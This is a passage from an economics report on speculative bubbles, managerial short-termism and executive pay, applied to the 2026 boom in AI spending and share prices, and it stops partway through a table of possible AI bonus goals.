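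Professional investors also risk losing clients if they stay out. Tiger Management, a hedge fund firm, refused to buy technology shares in the late 1990s because it considered them overpriced. It fell behind its rivals and closed before the shares crashed. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, also thought the shares were overpriced but held them. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said after the losses that led to his resignation in April 2000.

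### What hedge funds did in the internet boom

Hedge funds with large holdings have to report the American shares they own every quarter, and these reports are better evidence of how common this was than two anecdotes. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) collected the reports of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as shares in the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales.

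In March 2000, at the peak, these shares made up 31% of the hedge funds' holdings and 21% of the American market. The funds had bought heavily the previous summer, raising the proportion from 16% to 29% in one quarter. The reports leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares. They found no sign that the funds were offsetting their holdings by betting that prices would fall.

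The funds' trading looks more like skilful timing than simple belief in the technology, though Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work mainly descriptive. The funds tended to cut their holdings of individual companies before those companies' shares fell, and to move into others that were still rising. Their technology holdings earned about 4.5% a quarter more than comparable shares, and they had no such advantage in other industries. The funds in the sample owned only about 0.3% of all American shares, so they can't have caused the boom by themselves.

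*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) reports that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000, with hedge funds the most aggressive buyers among them. When prices began to fall, institutions sold broadly, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before and were left holding the shares.

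### Confusion or speculation? Evidence from the laboratory

In a real market, nobody knows for certain what a share is worth, so buyers may sincerely believe a high price is justified. Experimenters can remove this doubt by creating an asset and telling everyone what it will pay.

Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, let people trade an asset for 15 or 30 periods. At the end of each period, every owner received the same dividend, drawn at random from a distribution the traders knew. If the average dividend were 20 cents, for example, the asset would be worth about $3 at the start of 15 periods, $2.80 after the first dividend, and 20 cents before the last. In 14 of 22 experiments, the price rose well above this value and then crashed.

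Other researchers have repeated the result many times. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers that use the same design. Stopping the bubbles by explaining things to the traders has been surprisingly hard. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, conclude that traders reliably trade at the asset's true value only after the same group has been through the experience together.

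The effect of experience has two possible explanations. Traders may have been confused at first about a value that falls every period, or they may have understood it and learned from the crash that others would not keep buying. A later experiment by Lei, Noussair and Plott supports some role for confusion. They banned resale, so nobody could buy in the hope of selling at a higher price, and 6 of 36 people still made at least one purchase or sale that was bound to be a bad deal.

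*The Bubble Game* (Moinas and Pouget, 2012) separates the two explanations more cleanly. Moinas and Pouget told 234 business students in Toulouse that an asset was worth nothing. Three traders in a row could buy it, and each price was ten times the one before. Every student had €1. A student who declined to buy kept the euro, one who bought and resold got €10, and one who bought and couldn't resell got nothing. The experimenters supplied the rest of the purchase price and took the rest of the gain or loss. The students weren't told their place in line, but the price gave clues. For example, a student offered the asset at €1 had to be first.

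Some sessions had a maximum price, and anyone who saw it knew they were last. By backward induction, nobody should buy at any price when there is a maximum. Other sessions had no maximum, so a student could never be sure of being last.

| What the student could work out | Bought |
|---|---|
| Certainly last | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Certainly not last, with a maximum price | 77% |
| Certainly not last, with no maximum price | 100% |
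| Possibly last, with no maximum price | 54% |

Only the purchases in the top row must be mistakes, and there were few of them. Most students avoided the asset when they knew they couldn't resell it and bought it when they thought they could, so they were speculating deliberately. They also bought more often when the maximum price was further away, and when it took more steps of backward reasoning to see that nobody should buy.

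Speculating can make sense if even a few people buy by mistake. If 10% of people who are last in line buy, the person just before them has a 10% chance of winning €10, which is worth about as much as the €1 they would keep by refusing. The person one place earlier has better odds, because some people in the middle will buy too. In the sessions with no maximum, a student who might have been last had a three in seven chance of not being last. About half of the students in that position bought, so buying was worth about €2 on average.

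The game made speculation unusually attractive. Real share prices seldom rise tenfold from one buyer to the next, and the students could lose only €1. The game shows that people will knowingly buy a worthless asset to resell it, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the buyers of a real share are doing so. In the published version, Moinas and Pouget (2013) explain the students' choices by a mixture of imperfect calculation and a tendency to treat different situations as if they were alike. Confusion and speculation are therefore harder to separate than the table suggests.

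### When a very high price is reasonable

A share in a company with an uncertain future can be worth far more than an estimate based on the company's most likely future. So some people pay a high price for a share without counting on reselling it to someone who will pay even more.

A standard formula values a share at next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend's growth rate. Suppose the dividend is $1 and investors require a return of 10% a year.

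| Annual growth | Value of the share |
|---|---|
| 6% for certain | $25 |
| 3% | $14.29 |
| 9% | $100 |
| 3% or 9%, equally likely | $57.14 |

Expected growth is 6% in both the first row and the last, but uncertainty more than doubles the value because fast growth adds far more than slow growth takes away. Xiong reports that Pástor and Veronesi used an extended version of this argument to defend the prices of internet shares. The example exaggerates the effect, since no company can grow at 9% forever, but the principle applies to any technology with a small chance of an enormous payoff.

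A fair price of this kind can crash. If growth turns out to be 3%, the share falls from $57.14 to $14.29, a loss of 75%, and newspapers will call it a burst bubble. But the buyers made no mistake, because they had an equal chance of gaining 75%.

Xiong uses a common definition of a bubble as a long rise in prices that then collapses. Hindsight also misleads because this definition leaves out the rises that lasted. Amazon was one of the internet companies whose shares soared in the late 1990s, and it went on to become one of the largest companies in the world. Even some rises that collapsed left early buyers better off. American house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than a quarter, which still left them well above their 2000 level.

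### Are AI shares in a bubble?

The companies that supply AI look much healthier than the internet companies of 2000. At the peak that February, about 400 internet companies made up 6% of the American share market's value and 20% of its trading, and most made no profit. AI suppliers in 2026 are very profitable, and their second-quarter profits far exceeded analysts' forecasts.

The timing of the price rises also fits the view that investors were responding to real business. American technology shares rose steeply in the spring of 2026, before those results came out, and only slightly over the summer, as companies published them. This is what should happen if investors correctly foresaw higher profits and bought shares before companies reported them.

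But one company's AI profit often comes from another company's AI spending. Chipmakers and cloud providers can report excellent results as long as their customers keep buying, whether or not those customers earn anything from what they buy. A share that looks cheap compared with this year's profit may be expensive if the profit is temporary. The August forecast puts AI spending at $900 billion for 2026.

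If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, one year's spending of $900 billion has to bring in roughly $237 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take half of AI revenue, companies need about $475 billion in revenue a year. Companies that spent this much every year would eventually need five times as much revenue, because they would have five years' worth of equipment to pay for.

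The $237 billion figure depends heavily on how long the equipment remains useful. It would be $362 billion if the equipment lasted three years, and $146 billion if it lasted ten. Some of the income may also come through lower costs or better advertising, which no one will label as AI revenue. So far, earnings outside the technology industry show little sign of this income. That is equally compatible with a bubble and with an investment that takes several years to pay off.

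Investors have been choosier than in the internet boom, when a new name was often enough to raise a company's share price. Large companies have gained little from announcing AI plans, and by 2026 investors wanted to see some income from heavy AI spending. This suggests that investors don't reward every AI plan, but it isn't evidence against a bubble, because the hedge funds of 1999 were also choosy about which overpriced shares they bought.

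The case for a bubble in the large AI companies is weaker than it was for internet companies in 2000, because the AI companies make real profits. It is still substantial, because those profits depend on spending that most customers have yet to earn back. Restrictions on short selling probably explain little of these companies' share prices, since shares in a very large company are usually easy to borrow. If the shares are overpriced, the more likely reason is that professionals who doubt the prices are afraid to sell too early.

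### One company or the whole sector

A bubble in one company is weak evidence about the sector, and a sector can be overpriced even if nobody is too optimistic about it. Suppose, as before, that no one can sell short, and that investors agree two AI companies will together be worth $200 but disagree about which will do better.

| | Company A | Company B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group's valuation | $120 | $80 | $200 |
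| The other group's valuation | $80 | $120 | $200 |
| Share price | $120 | $120 | $240 |

The investors who value each company most highly set its price, so the two together cost $240 although everyone values the pair at $200. Investors may disagree strongly about a part while agreeing about the whole, so a single parent company that owned both AI businesses would sell for $200. Scheinkman and Xiong use similar reasoning to explain how Palm could be worth more than its parent, 3Com.

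Conversely, most companies can fail in a sector that investors have priced correctly. Imagine ten AI companies with equal chances of winning a market that will make the winner worth $100 billion and the others worth nothing. A fair price is $10 billion each, even though nine of the ten will become worthless. At $20 billion each, the sector would cost twice what it can be worth, yet a buyer of any one company would only have to believe it had a 20% chance of winning to think the price was fair.

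## Why do managers court a share price they expect to fall back?

An investor who buys an overpriced share can sell it next week, but managers who promise more than their company can deliver will probably still be in their jobs when investors find out. So it isn't obvious why they would make such promises.

In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen used similar reasoning to dismiss the complaint that share markets make managers short-sighted. He argued that investors are hard to fool for long, so managers who want a high share price should run the company well. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) showed with a model that managers can sacrifice the company's future even when investors aren't fooled.

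### Boosting profits without fooling anyone

Suppose the invented trucking company would naturally earn $2 million a year. Its managers can add $200,000 to this year's profit by putting off driver training and cutting customer service, but doing so would reduce next year's profit by $300,000. Investors see the reported profit but not how the managers produced it, so they have to guess what the company would have earned without these measures.

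| Investors' estimate of natural profit | Managers leave profit alone | Managers boost it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect no boost | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Investors expect a boost | $1.8 million | $2.0 million |

Managers who boost profit raise investors' estimate by $200,000, whatever investors expect. If investors expect honesty, managers can gain by deceiving them, so honesty doesn't last. Once investors expect a boost, managers who don't provide one seem to be running a weaker company. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides end up worse off because neither can rely on the other to cooperate.

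If investors require a return of 10% and treat half of any change in profit as permanent, skipping a boost lowers the company's market value by $1 million. But boosting profit every year also lowers its value. Each year the company gains $200,000 from the new boost and pays $300,000 for the previous one, so it earns $1.9 million instead of $2 million. Investors correctly value it at $19 million, instead of the $20 million it would be worth without the boosts.

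Stein also works out how far managers will go. They keep pulling profit forward until the last extra dollar costs this much next year:

cost next year = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r)

r is the return investors require, α is the weight they put on current profit when they forecast future profit, and π is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at today's price. An extra dollar of profit brings a dollar of dividends now and raises the company's market value by α ÷ r. Managers benefit from the higher value only on the shares they sell, and next year's cost hurts them only on the shares they keep.

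The same formula gives the lowest return managers will accept on an investment that reduces current profit. If r is 10%, they should accept any such investment that earns more than 10%.

| Fraction sold at today's price (π) | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 16% | 27% | 45% |
| 10% | 22% | 47% | 83% |

The exact percentages depend on Stein's simplifying assumptions, but they show how a small need to sell can distort decisions. Executives may be selling their own shares, but the company may also have to issue new ones, its shareholders may need cash, or a takeover bidder may force them to sell at the market price. In each case the price on the day of the sale matters, even if everyone expects it to fall later. Managers of a company with plenty of cash have less reason to worry about it.

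The model applies only to spending that outsiders can't easily identify. Investors can see a new factory, so managers gain little by cancelling it. But training, customer service and low prices meant to win new customers all look to them like ordinary costs or weak sales.

That also makes short-sightedness hard to measure from company accounts, so researchers have often asked managers directly. A 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal found that most executives would sacrifice long-term value to meet short-term profit targets, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Managers have reason to fear missing these targets. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* reports that share returns are almost 1% lower at companies that just miss profit forecasts, although a miss may also reveal real problems.

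Stein cites an older survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies, in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. The survey is a weak argument for ignoring shareholders. Some observers credited Japan's success to its executives' patience, but Japanese share prices began a long collapse within weeks of Stein's publication.

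### Does silence about AI look like having no plan?

Stein's model is about profits, and applying it to AI announcements is this report's inference. Suppose investors believe a typical company announces twice what it will spend on AI. If the trucking company plans to spend $1 million and announces $2 million, investors will correctly guess $1 million. If it announces the true figure, they will guess $500,000. If it announces nothing, they may conclude it has no plan.

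Managers might then keep announcing AI plans to avoid a penalty, even though the announcements do little for large companies' share prices. Basnet and colleagues found relative losses among silent or vague companies, which fits this explanation. But average reactions would also be small if investors ignored AI plans. If a company keeps quiet when investors expect a plan, its share price should fall under the first explanation but not under the second.

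Investors have driven down the share prices of companies they thought AI would hurt, such as service and logistics companies in early 2026. Those falls don't show whether a company can protect its share price by presenting itself as a user of AI. Testing that would require comparing threatened companies that had announced AI plans with similar ones that had not.

The analogy is weakest for vague announcements. The expense of boosting profits limits how much managers do it, but a sentence about "embracing AI" costs almost nothing. Investors have little reason to give such a sentence any weight, and in Europe they responded better to specific announcements. The greater danger is that managers will start a poor project to make their claims believable. A company that spends $10 million on a system looks serious about AI, even if the system will save only $4 million.

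### When investors change what they reward

Share prices can also influence which goals managers pursue. *Growth vs. Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a company that can put its effort into increasing sales or into earning more on each sale, for example by cutting costs. If its managers care about the current share price, they favour whichever goal investors are paying more attention to.

The company's strategy in turn affects which figures investors focus on. If a company is pursuing growth, its sales show how well it is succeeding, so investors sensibly give them more weight. This makes growth even more attractive to managers. According to *Growth vs. Margins*, this feedback can make a company's sales and output swing even when nothing outside the company changes.

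A similar shift may be under way in AI, though this too is an inference. While investors were excited by AI spending, managers had reason to announce larger budgets. By mid-2026 investors wanted to see income from that spending, so managers will probably now talk more about AI revenue and savings. Announcing layoffs and attributing them to AI suits this demand particularly well, because investors can expect lower costs.

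The change in emphasis should discourage managers from buying equipment they can't use, but it may also lead them to drop a sound project that needs three more years to produce any income.

### Building what investors overvalue

Stein's managers cut back on good investments. Managers may also make bad ones because investors currently overvalue them, which economists call catering.

Suppose the trucking company already has $10 million in cash and spends it on the AI system that will save only $4 million. Investors think the system will save $15 million, so the company's market value rises by $5 million. When they learn the truth, it falls to $6 million below where it started.

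If the existing shareholders sell 60% of their shares before then, they gain $3 million on those shares and lose $2.4 million on the rest. Managers acting for these shareholders could therefore approve the project, even though the people who buy the shares will lose $6.6 million. The project benefits the existing shareholders only if they sell more than about 55% of their shares in time. Unlike Allbirds, the trucking company doesn't need to issue new shares for this to work.

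Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, looked for such behaviour at American companies. A share price may be high for good reasons, so they used discretionary accruals, rather than the price itself, as a sign of overvaluation. Accruals are profit that a company has recorded but not yet received in cash, such as unpaid invoices, and the discretionary part is the amount beyond what seems normal for the business. Investors who take those profits at face value tend to pay too much for the shares.

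Companies with more discretionary accruals invested unusually heavily, and companies that did so had low share returns afterwards. Growth alone wouldn't explain the low returns, though it could explain the link between accruals and investment, because a growing company might have many unpaid invoices and good reasons to invest without being overvalued.

Polk and Sapienza also found that investment responded more strongly to accruals at companies that spent heavily on research and at those whose shares traded often. Both results fit catering, because outsiders find research hard to value and shareholders who trade often are more likely to sell before an investment's true value becomes clear. AI projects are also hard for outsiders to value, so they are a plausible place to look for the same behaviour.

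Companies that need to raise money have a different reason to want a high share price. Baker, Stein and Wurgler argue that a company with a stockpile of cash and no debt can ignore irrational movements in its share price, but one that must sell shares to pay for its projects may drop those projects if its shares are too cheap. By the same logic, high share prices let such companies fund projects they otherwise couldn't, including good ones.

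The effect of share prices on investment across the whole economy is easy to exaggerate. *Stock Market and Investment* points out that companies did not sharply increase investment during the share boom of the late 1920s or slash it after the crash of 1987. Even when share prices and investment rise together, prices may be rising only because investors correctly expect companies to have more good investment opportunities.

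### How an overvalued company gets trapped

By 2004 Jensen was arguing, in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, that a high share price could itself ruin a company. He reasoned that a substantially overvalued company can earn enough to justify its price only by luck, so its managers must either disappoint investors or keep finding ways to support expectations they can't meet.

The trucking company earns $2 million a year, which makes it worth $20 million, but excitement has pushed its market value to $60 million. For investors who require a 10% return, that price makes sense only if they expect profit to grow by about 6.7% a year forever.

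| Year | Profit investors expect | Profit if nothing changes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | None |
| 2 | $2.13 million | $2.00 million | $0.13 million |
| 3 | $2.28 million | $2.00 million | $0.28 million |
| 6 | $2.76 million | $2.00 million | $0.76 million |

The managers could probably find $130,000 in the second year by delaying some maintenance. By the sixth year they would need a much bigger source of profit or a more exciting story about the future. If they admitted the share price was too high, it would fall at once and shareholders would blame them. Announcing an ambitious AI plan would delay shareholders' disappointment.

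*Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* warns that such pressures "almost inevitably" destroy some or all of a company's core value, and gives Enron, WorldCom, Nortel and eToys as examples. Four famous disasters don't justify so strong a conclusion. A company can also sell shares at the high price and invest the money well, or let the price fall without doing anything drastic.

Jensen's theory and Stein's suggest different remedies. In Stein's theory, managers behave badly even when the share price is exactly right, so more accurate prices wouldn't stop them. Short sellers and sceptical analysts would help the managers Jensen worries about, by keeping the price down in the first place.

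### The case for market pressure

Shareholder pressure can stop managers from wasting money. Managers may enjoy running a large company or an exciting project, whether or not it makes money, and many would like to invest without having to convince anyone. A manager who wants to spend $10 million on an AI system worth $4 million is more likely to drop the plan if investors can see that it will lose money.

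The same evidence often fits both views. Stein discusses a study by Kaplan of companies that private investors had bought mainly with borrowed money. These companies cut costs and investment, which could mean that they eliminated waste or that they gave up good projects. A company that stops cutting its prices to win customers looks more efficient in its accounts, at least for a while.

Short-term investors can also favour long-term projects. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that if a company announces a good long-term project, its shares should rise immediately, so someone who plans to sell next week gains from a project that will pay off in ten years. This requires investors to recognise a good project, which they can't do in Stein's model because the spending is hidden.

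Markets have also funded companies with no profits, such as Stein's example, the biotechnology company Genentech. Investors know they can learn little about a start-up's future from its current losses, so α is close to zero and managers are under much less pressure to boost profits than at a mature company. A money manager told Stein that analysts of such companies joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors should be similarly patient with an AI developer. But if they can't judge it by its profits, they will have to rely more on its plans and demonstrations, and its managers may be more tempted to exaggerate those.

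The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation sees the AI boom as strong evidence against short-sightedness, since American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other long-term projects. This spending is good evidence that listed companies can make large investments, but it is also consistent with Stein's model, which predicts that managers will protect visible investments such as data centres. A company could build a data centre while cutting the staff training that would make it useful.

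A rise in the share price also doesn't show that managers are investing enough. If managers approve only projects that return at least 45%, investors will be pleased to hear about any project that passes, even if the managers rejected many others that would return 20%.

### Would less frequent reporting help?

How a company must report its spending can affect what it spends. Stein describes Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in young technology companies. Analog's reported profits left out the young companies' losses until 1985, when a change in accounting standards forced Analog to include them. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987. Analog's own research spending kept growing. One company can't prove the point, but Stein's theory predicts this pattern.

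If publishing quarterly results makes managers short-sighted, reporting less often might let them think further ahead. That is one argument for the SEC's proposal to let companies file one half-year report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. The annual report would remain compulsory. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, presents the change as a way to encourage companies to go public and stay public, and argues that companies and their investors should choose how often the companies report.

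Business organizations have largely supported the proposal, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting Draws* (2026). Opponents include the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include pension funds and endowments. Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026) reports that the SEC had received more than 200,000 comment letters by August, and that Atkins said many of the writers had misunderstood the rule.

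In late November, before any final decision, professors objected that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Only two of the SEC's five commissioner seats are filled (Behar, 2026, *A one-person quorum*), so very few people will decide the matter.

Britain tried something similar in 2014, when it stopped requiring quarterly reports. Fewer than 10% of companies stopped issuing them, according to Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no significant increase in long-term investment at the companies that did stop. With so few companies, a modest effect could easily be missed, and because they chose to stop, they may not be typical. Still, Britain's experience suggests that most companies would continue to report quarterly because investors expect it.

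Evidence from places that required more frequent reports is mixed. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which opposes the SEC's proposal, summarises much of this evidence in its letter.

| Study | Change or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraft and colleagues | American companies reported more often, 1950–1970 | Investment in fixed assets fell |
| Fu and colleagues | More frequent reporting | Fewer or less valuable patents |
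| Ernstberger and colleagues | EU companies had to give quarterly information | Managers did more to meet quarterly targets |
| Hillegeist and colleagues | US and EU companies reported more often | Investment decisions improved, and profitability rose for up to five years |
| Knappstein and colleagues | German companies gave less quarterly information | Outside investors in smaller companies were at a greater disadvantage |

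The fall in American investment is the best evidence for the SEC's argument, but the Committee attributes it to closer monitoring, which it says stopped managers from pursuing wasteful growth. The investment figures alone don't show which explanation is right. The patent result is harder to explain as a reduction in waste, though patents are an imperfect measure of useful research.

The Committee also overstates its case when it cites Stein as showing that frequent reporting doesn't cause short-sightedness, because Stein's model never varies how often companies report. The model does suggest that halving the number of reports would leave much of the pressure in place, since companies would still need to raise money and managers would still fear takeovers. Each remaining report might matter more, because six months of profit is a better guide to the future than three.

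Investors seem to agree that the reporting calendar is a minor cause. In a survey described in a letter on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85% said managers' incentives and pay mattered significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting frequency. But investors are not neutral, because they have their own reasons to want frequent reports.

The proposal would probably change little about AI announcements. NIRI's *SEC Semiannual Financial Reporting Resources* explains that companies could still publish quarterly results and hold earnings calls. They could also issue a press release about AI on any day. If a company published nothing between half-yearly reports, investors might judge it by its competitors' news. Arif and De George found that the shares of half-yearly reporters reacted almost twice as strongly to other companies' results, and that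 part of the reaction later reversed. In an AI boom, that could increase the pressure to announce something.

Less frequent reporting would also make some promises harder to check. A company that announces an AI plan in January currently has to publish first-quarter accounts in the spring. Under the proposal, investors might have to wait until the summer for accounts that cover any time after the announcement, and by then the company might already have sold new shares.

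## Does pay in shares make executives promote AI?

If the invented trucking company spends $10 million on an AI system that saves only $4 million, a chief executive who owns 300,000 of the company's 10 million shares loses 3% of the $6 million waste, or $180,000, while one on a fixed salary loses nothing. The main argument for paying executives in shares is that they will then care how a project affects the company's value. But this assumes that the share price reflects the project's real value by the time the executive sells.

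### Selling before or after the truth comes out

Suppose the company already has the $10 million in cash and its shares trade at $2. It announces the AI system in January, and excitement triples the share price to $6. Eighteen months later investors learn how little the system saves, and the price falls to $1.40, because the company is now worth $14 million instead of $20 million. Two executives each have 300,000 shares. One can sell after a year and the other after five.

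| Time | Share price | Can sell after one year | Must hold for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | $2.00 | Holds $600,000 | Holds $600,000 |
| Month 1 | $6.00 | Holds $1.8 million | Holds $1.8 million |
| Month 12 | $6.00 | Sells for $1.8 million | Holds $1.8 million |
| Month 18 | $1.40 | Has already sold | Holds $420,000 |
| Year 5 | $1.40 | | Sells for $420,000 |

The bad project earns one executive $1.2 million and costs the other $180,000. Yet at the time of the announcement they own the same number of shares and have the same delta, so delta can't tell them apart. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, measure the pressure to raise today's price differently:

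short-term incentive = shares held × fraction the executive expects to sell this quarter × share price

In month 12 this is worth $1.8 million to the executive who is about to sell and nothing to the one who has to wait. The five-year rule works here only because the project's failure becomes known within five years. It would do less to discourage a project whose failure took seven years to show.

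### Why shareholders might want short-term pay

*Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) shows that shareholders may deliberately choose short vesting periods, even though these look like a mistake or a favour from a board too friendly with its chief executive. The theory builds on the idea that a share is worth more to an investor who can resell it to an optimist.

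Suppose the trucking company is worth $20 million and its chief executive has time for only one of two projects. Better route planning will add $2 million, and every investor agrees on that. An AI venture will cost the company $1 million on average, but next year half of the investors will think it has added $5 million, and the other half will think it has cost $7 million. Nobody knows yet which half they will be in. If short selling is impossible, the optimists will set the price.

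| | Route planning | AI venture |
|---|---|---|
| Market value next year | $22 million | $25 million |
| Average value once results are known | $22 million | $19 million |
| Pay of 1% of next year's market value | $220,000 | $250,000 |
| Pay of 1% of the eventual value | $220,000 | $190,000 |

Today's shareholders should prefer the AI venture. Those who turn pessimistic can sell at a price that values the company at $25 million, and those who turn optimistic will keep shares they believe are worth that price. To get the venture, today's shareholders need to tie the chief executive's pay to next year's share price. The eventual owners hold shares that value the company at $25 million, although it is worth $19 million on average.

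In this account, the chief executive does what the shareholders want. But Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, two law professors, have argued that executives have too much influence over the boards that set their pay. If they are right, short-term pay should be most common where boards are weak, and giving shareholders more power should reduce it. Short-term pay should instead be most common where investors disagree and trade a lot, even at companies with excellent boards, if Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong are right, and giving shareholders more power might increase it.

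*Pay for Short-Term Performance* (2005), a companion paper by the same three economists, calls the late-1990s technology bubble the root cause of the pay scandals that followed. This claim is hard to test with one bubble because weak boards and a speculative market existed at the same time. In *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021) sought a cleaner test by studying an outside change to short-selling limits, and they report support for the theory. Easier short selling shrinks the resale premium, so shareholders gain less from encouraging the chief executive to pursue it.

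Both explanations could be partly right. A board might give its chief executive early vesting as a favour, and shareholders might not object because they expect to sell early too.

### News in the month when shares vest

A chief executive who sells shares in a month full of good news may have saved up the news for the sale, or may have sold because the news had raised the price. A strong month for the whole industry could also explain both the news and the sale.

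Vesting dates are useful to researchers because companies set them long in advance. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues point out in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (2018) that the average vesting period in their data was three years, and a board could hardly predict that far ahead which month would bring good news. Chief executives also tend to sell soon after vesting, and they sold some shares in 57% of the months in which shares vested. Researchers can therefore use the vesting schedule to predict sales and ignore the sales that executives decided on at the last minute.

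Edmans and colleagues sorted 337,547 news releases by whether the chief executive could probably control the timing. They classed product launches, client announcements and conferences as discretionary, and quarterly results and annual meetings as non-discretionary. In months when the vesting schedule predicted that the chief executive would sell shares, companies released 0.57 more discretionary items, or 20% of the monthly average. The increase came from positive news. The number of non-discretionary items didn't change.

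Companies also released less news in the months just before and after. This suggests that chief executives mostly moved announcements they would have made anyway.

The gains were small. One discretionary news item in a vesting month was followed by an abnormal return of 0.40% over 16 days, which shrank to 0.25% over 31 days. When news came out close to a vesting date, the chief executive's first sale typically followed five days later. The average chief executive had $5.26 million of shares and options vest in a year, and 0.40% of that is $21,040. Edmans and colleagues don't claim to have found a serious conflict between executives and shareholders, and they note that moving an announcement is legal.

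A chief executive can bring forward or hold back news of an AI product or partnership by a few weeks, but changing when a real product is announced is much less harmful than inventing one. Vague announcements are closer to AI washing. A study by Cohn, Gurun and Moussawi, which Edmans and colleagues cite, found that chief executives with stronger short-term incentives made product and client announcements with more filler and fewer specifics, and that investors responded to them less favourably.

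### Vesting and investment

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen used the same idea to study spending. They estimated how much of each chief executive's pay would vest in each quarter between 2006 and 2010, which gave 26,724 quarterly estimates, and compared each company with itself over time. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets. For the median company, with assets of $856 million, that is about $1.8 million a year.

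These companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts in the same quarter and to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin. Chief executives' share sales clustered right after the optimistic forecasts, though partly because companies often allow insiders to trade only then.

It makes sense that the cuts were modest. In an average quarter, $785,000 of a chief executive's shares and options vested, while $5.7 million had yet to vest. A temporary 1% rise in the share price would add about $7,850 to the vesting part, but a lasting fall of 0.14% would take about as much from the unvested part. An executive whose award is mostly unvested therefore has good reason to avoid doing much lasting damage to the share price.

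Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, identifies two problems with this kind of research. Companies don't assign pay contracts at random, and even if a contract changes what an executive does, the change may not harm the company. Using vesting dates avoids much of the first problem. Boards might still have timed shares to vest when they expected few good investments, but Edmans, Fang and Lewellen's results held when they counted only awards at least two years old, which boards would have found harder to time.

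The second and more serious difficulty is that a chief executive who cuts spending may be cutting waste. A general drive for efficiency should have had other effects too, but costs didn't fall relative to sales and sales growth didn't change. The link between vesting and cuts was also generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have more reason to study a company's long-term value. These findings are reasonable but indirect grounds for suspecting short-sightedness, because nobody can observe what the cancelled projects would have earned.

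The executives spent less as their shares vested, which counts against the idea that pay in shares makes executives waste money on AI. The finding fits better with executives promoting AI without spending to match. An executive with shares about to vest might announce an AI project now and put off paying for it.

### When the calendar explains the pattern

Vesting dates can mislead researchers even when companies fix them years ahead. Several studies had found that companies buy back more of their own shares when their chief executive's shares vest, as if to support the price. In *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases*, Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same correlation in monthly data on 2,377 American companies from 2006 to 2019, but showed that it arises because the calendar affects the timing of both.

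Most companies publish results early in the second month of a quarter. Many avoid trading in their own shares in the weeks before, when they know things that investors don't, so the volume of buybacks rises by 42% on average from the first month of a quarter to the second. Companies also tend to award shares in the ten days after announcing results. Those shares vest on anniversaries of the award, so the vesting dates also tend to fall in the busy period for buybacks.

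Once Dittmann and colleagues accounted for the month of the financial year and for these trading bans, the correlation between vesting and buybacks disappeared. Companies were less likely to buy back shares in months when the chief executive sold. When a chief executive sold during the first year of a buyback programme, the company's shares did unusually well over the next four years, whereas they should have done badly if the company had been propping up the price for the executive's benefit.

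This problem is less likely to affect the news study than the buyback studies. The news study accounts for the months when companies announce results, and it finds the same pattern at companies with and without trading bans. But it uses monthly data too, and companies might hold conferences or announce products soon after their results for reasons unrelated to pay. The investment study compares whole quarters and allows for seasonal patterns, so the timing of results within a quarter should matter little.

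There is less direct evidence for AI. Li found that AI talk rose more after ChatGPT's release at companies whose chief executives had high deltas, but delta includes shares that an executive can't sell for years. A better test would compare a company's AI announcements in vesting months with those in other months, after accounting for the calendar. Until someone does this, the evidence that pay in shares affects AI announcements comes mostly from studies of other news.

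### AI goals in executive pay

A board that wants its executives to make good use of AI can also pay for AI goals directly. How well this works depends on what the board can measure. The trucking company's board might consider these four goals for the annual bonus:

| Goal | How the board would check it | How an executive could meet it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| "Advance the company's AI strategy" | By forming an opinion | Give a good presentation |
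| 80% of dispatchers use AI tools | Count the users | Order everyone to log in |
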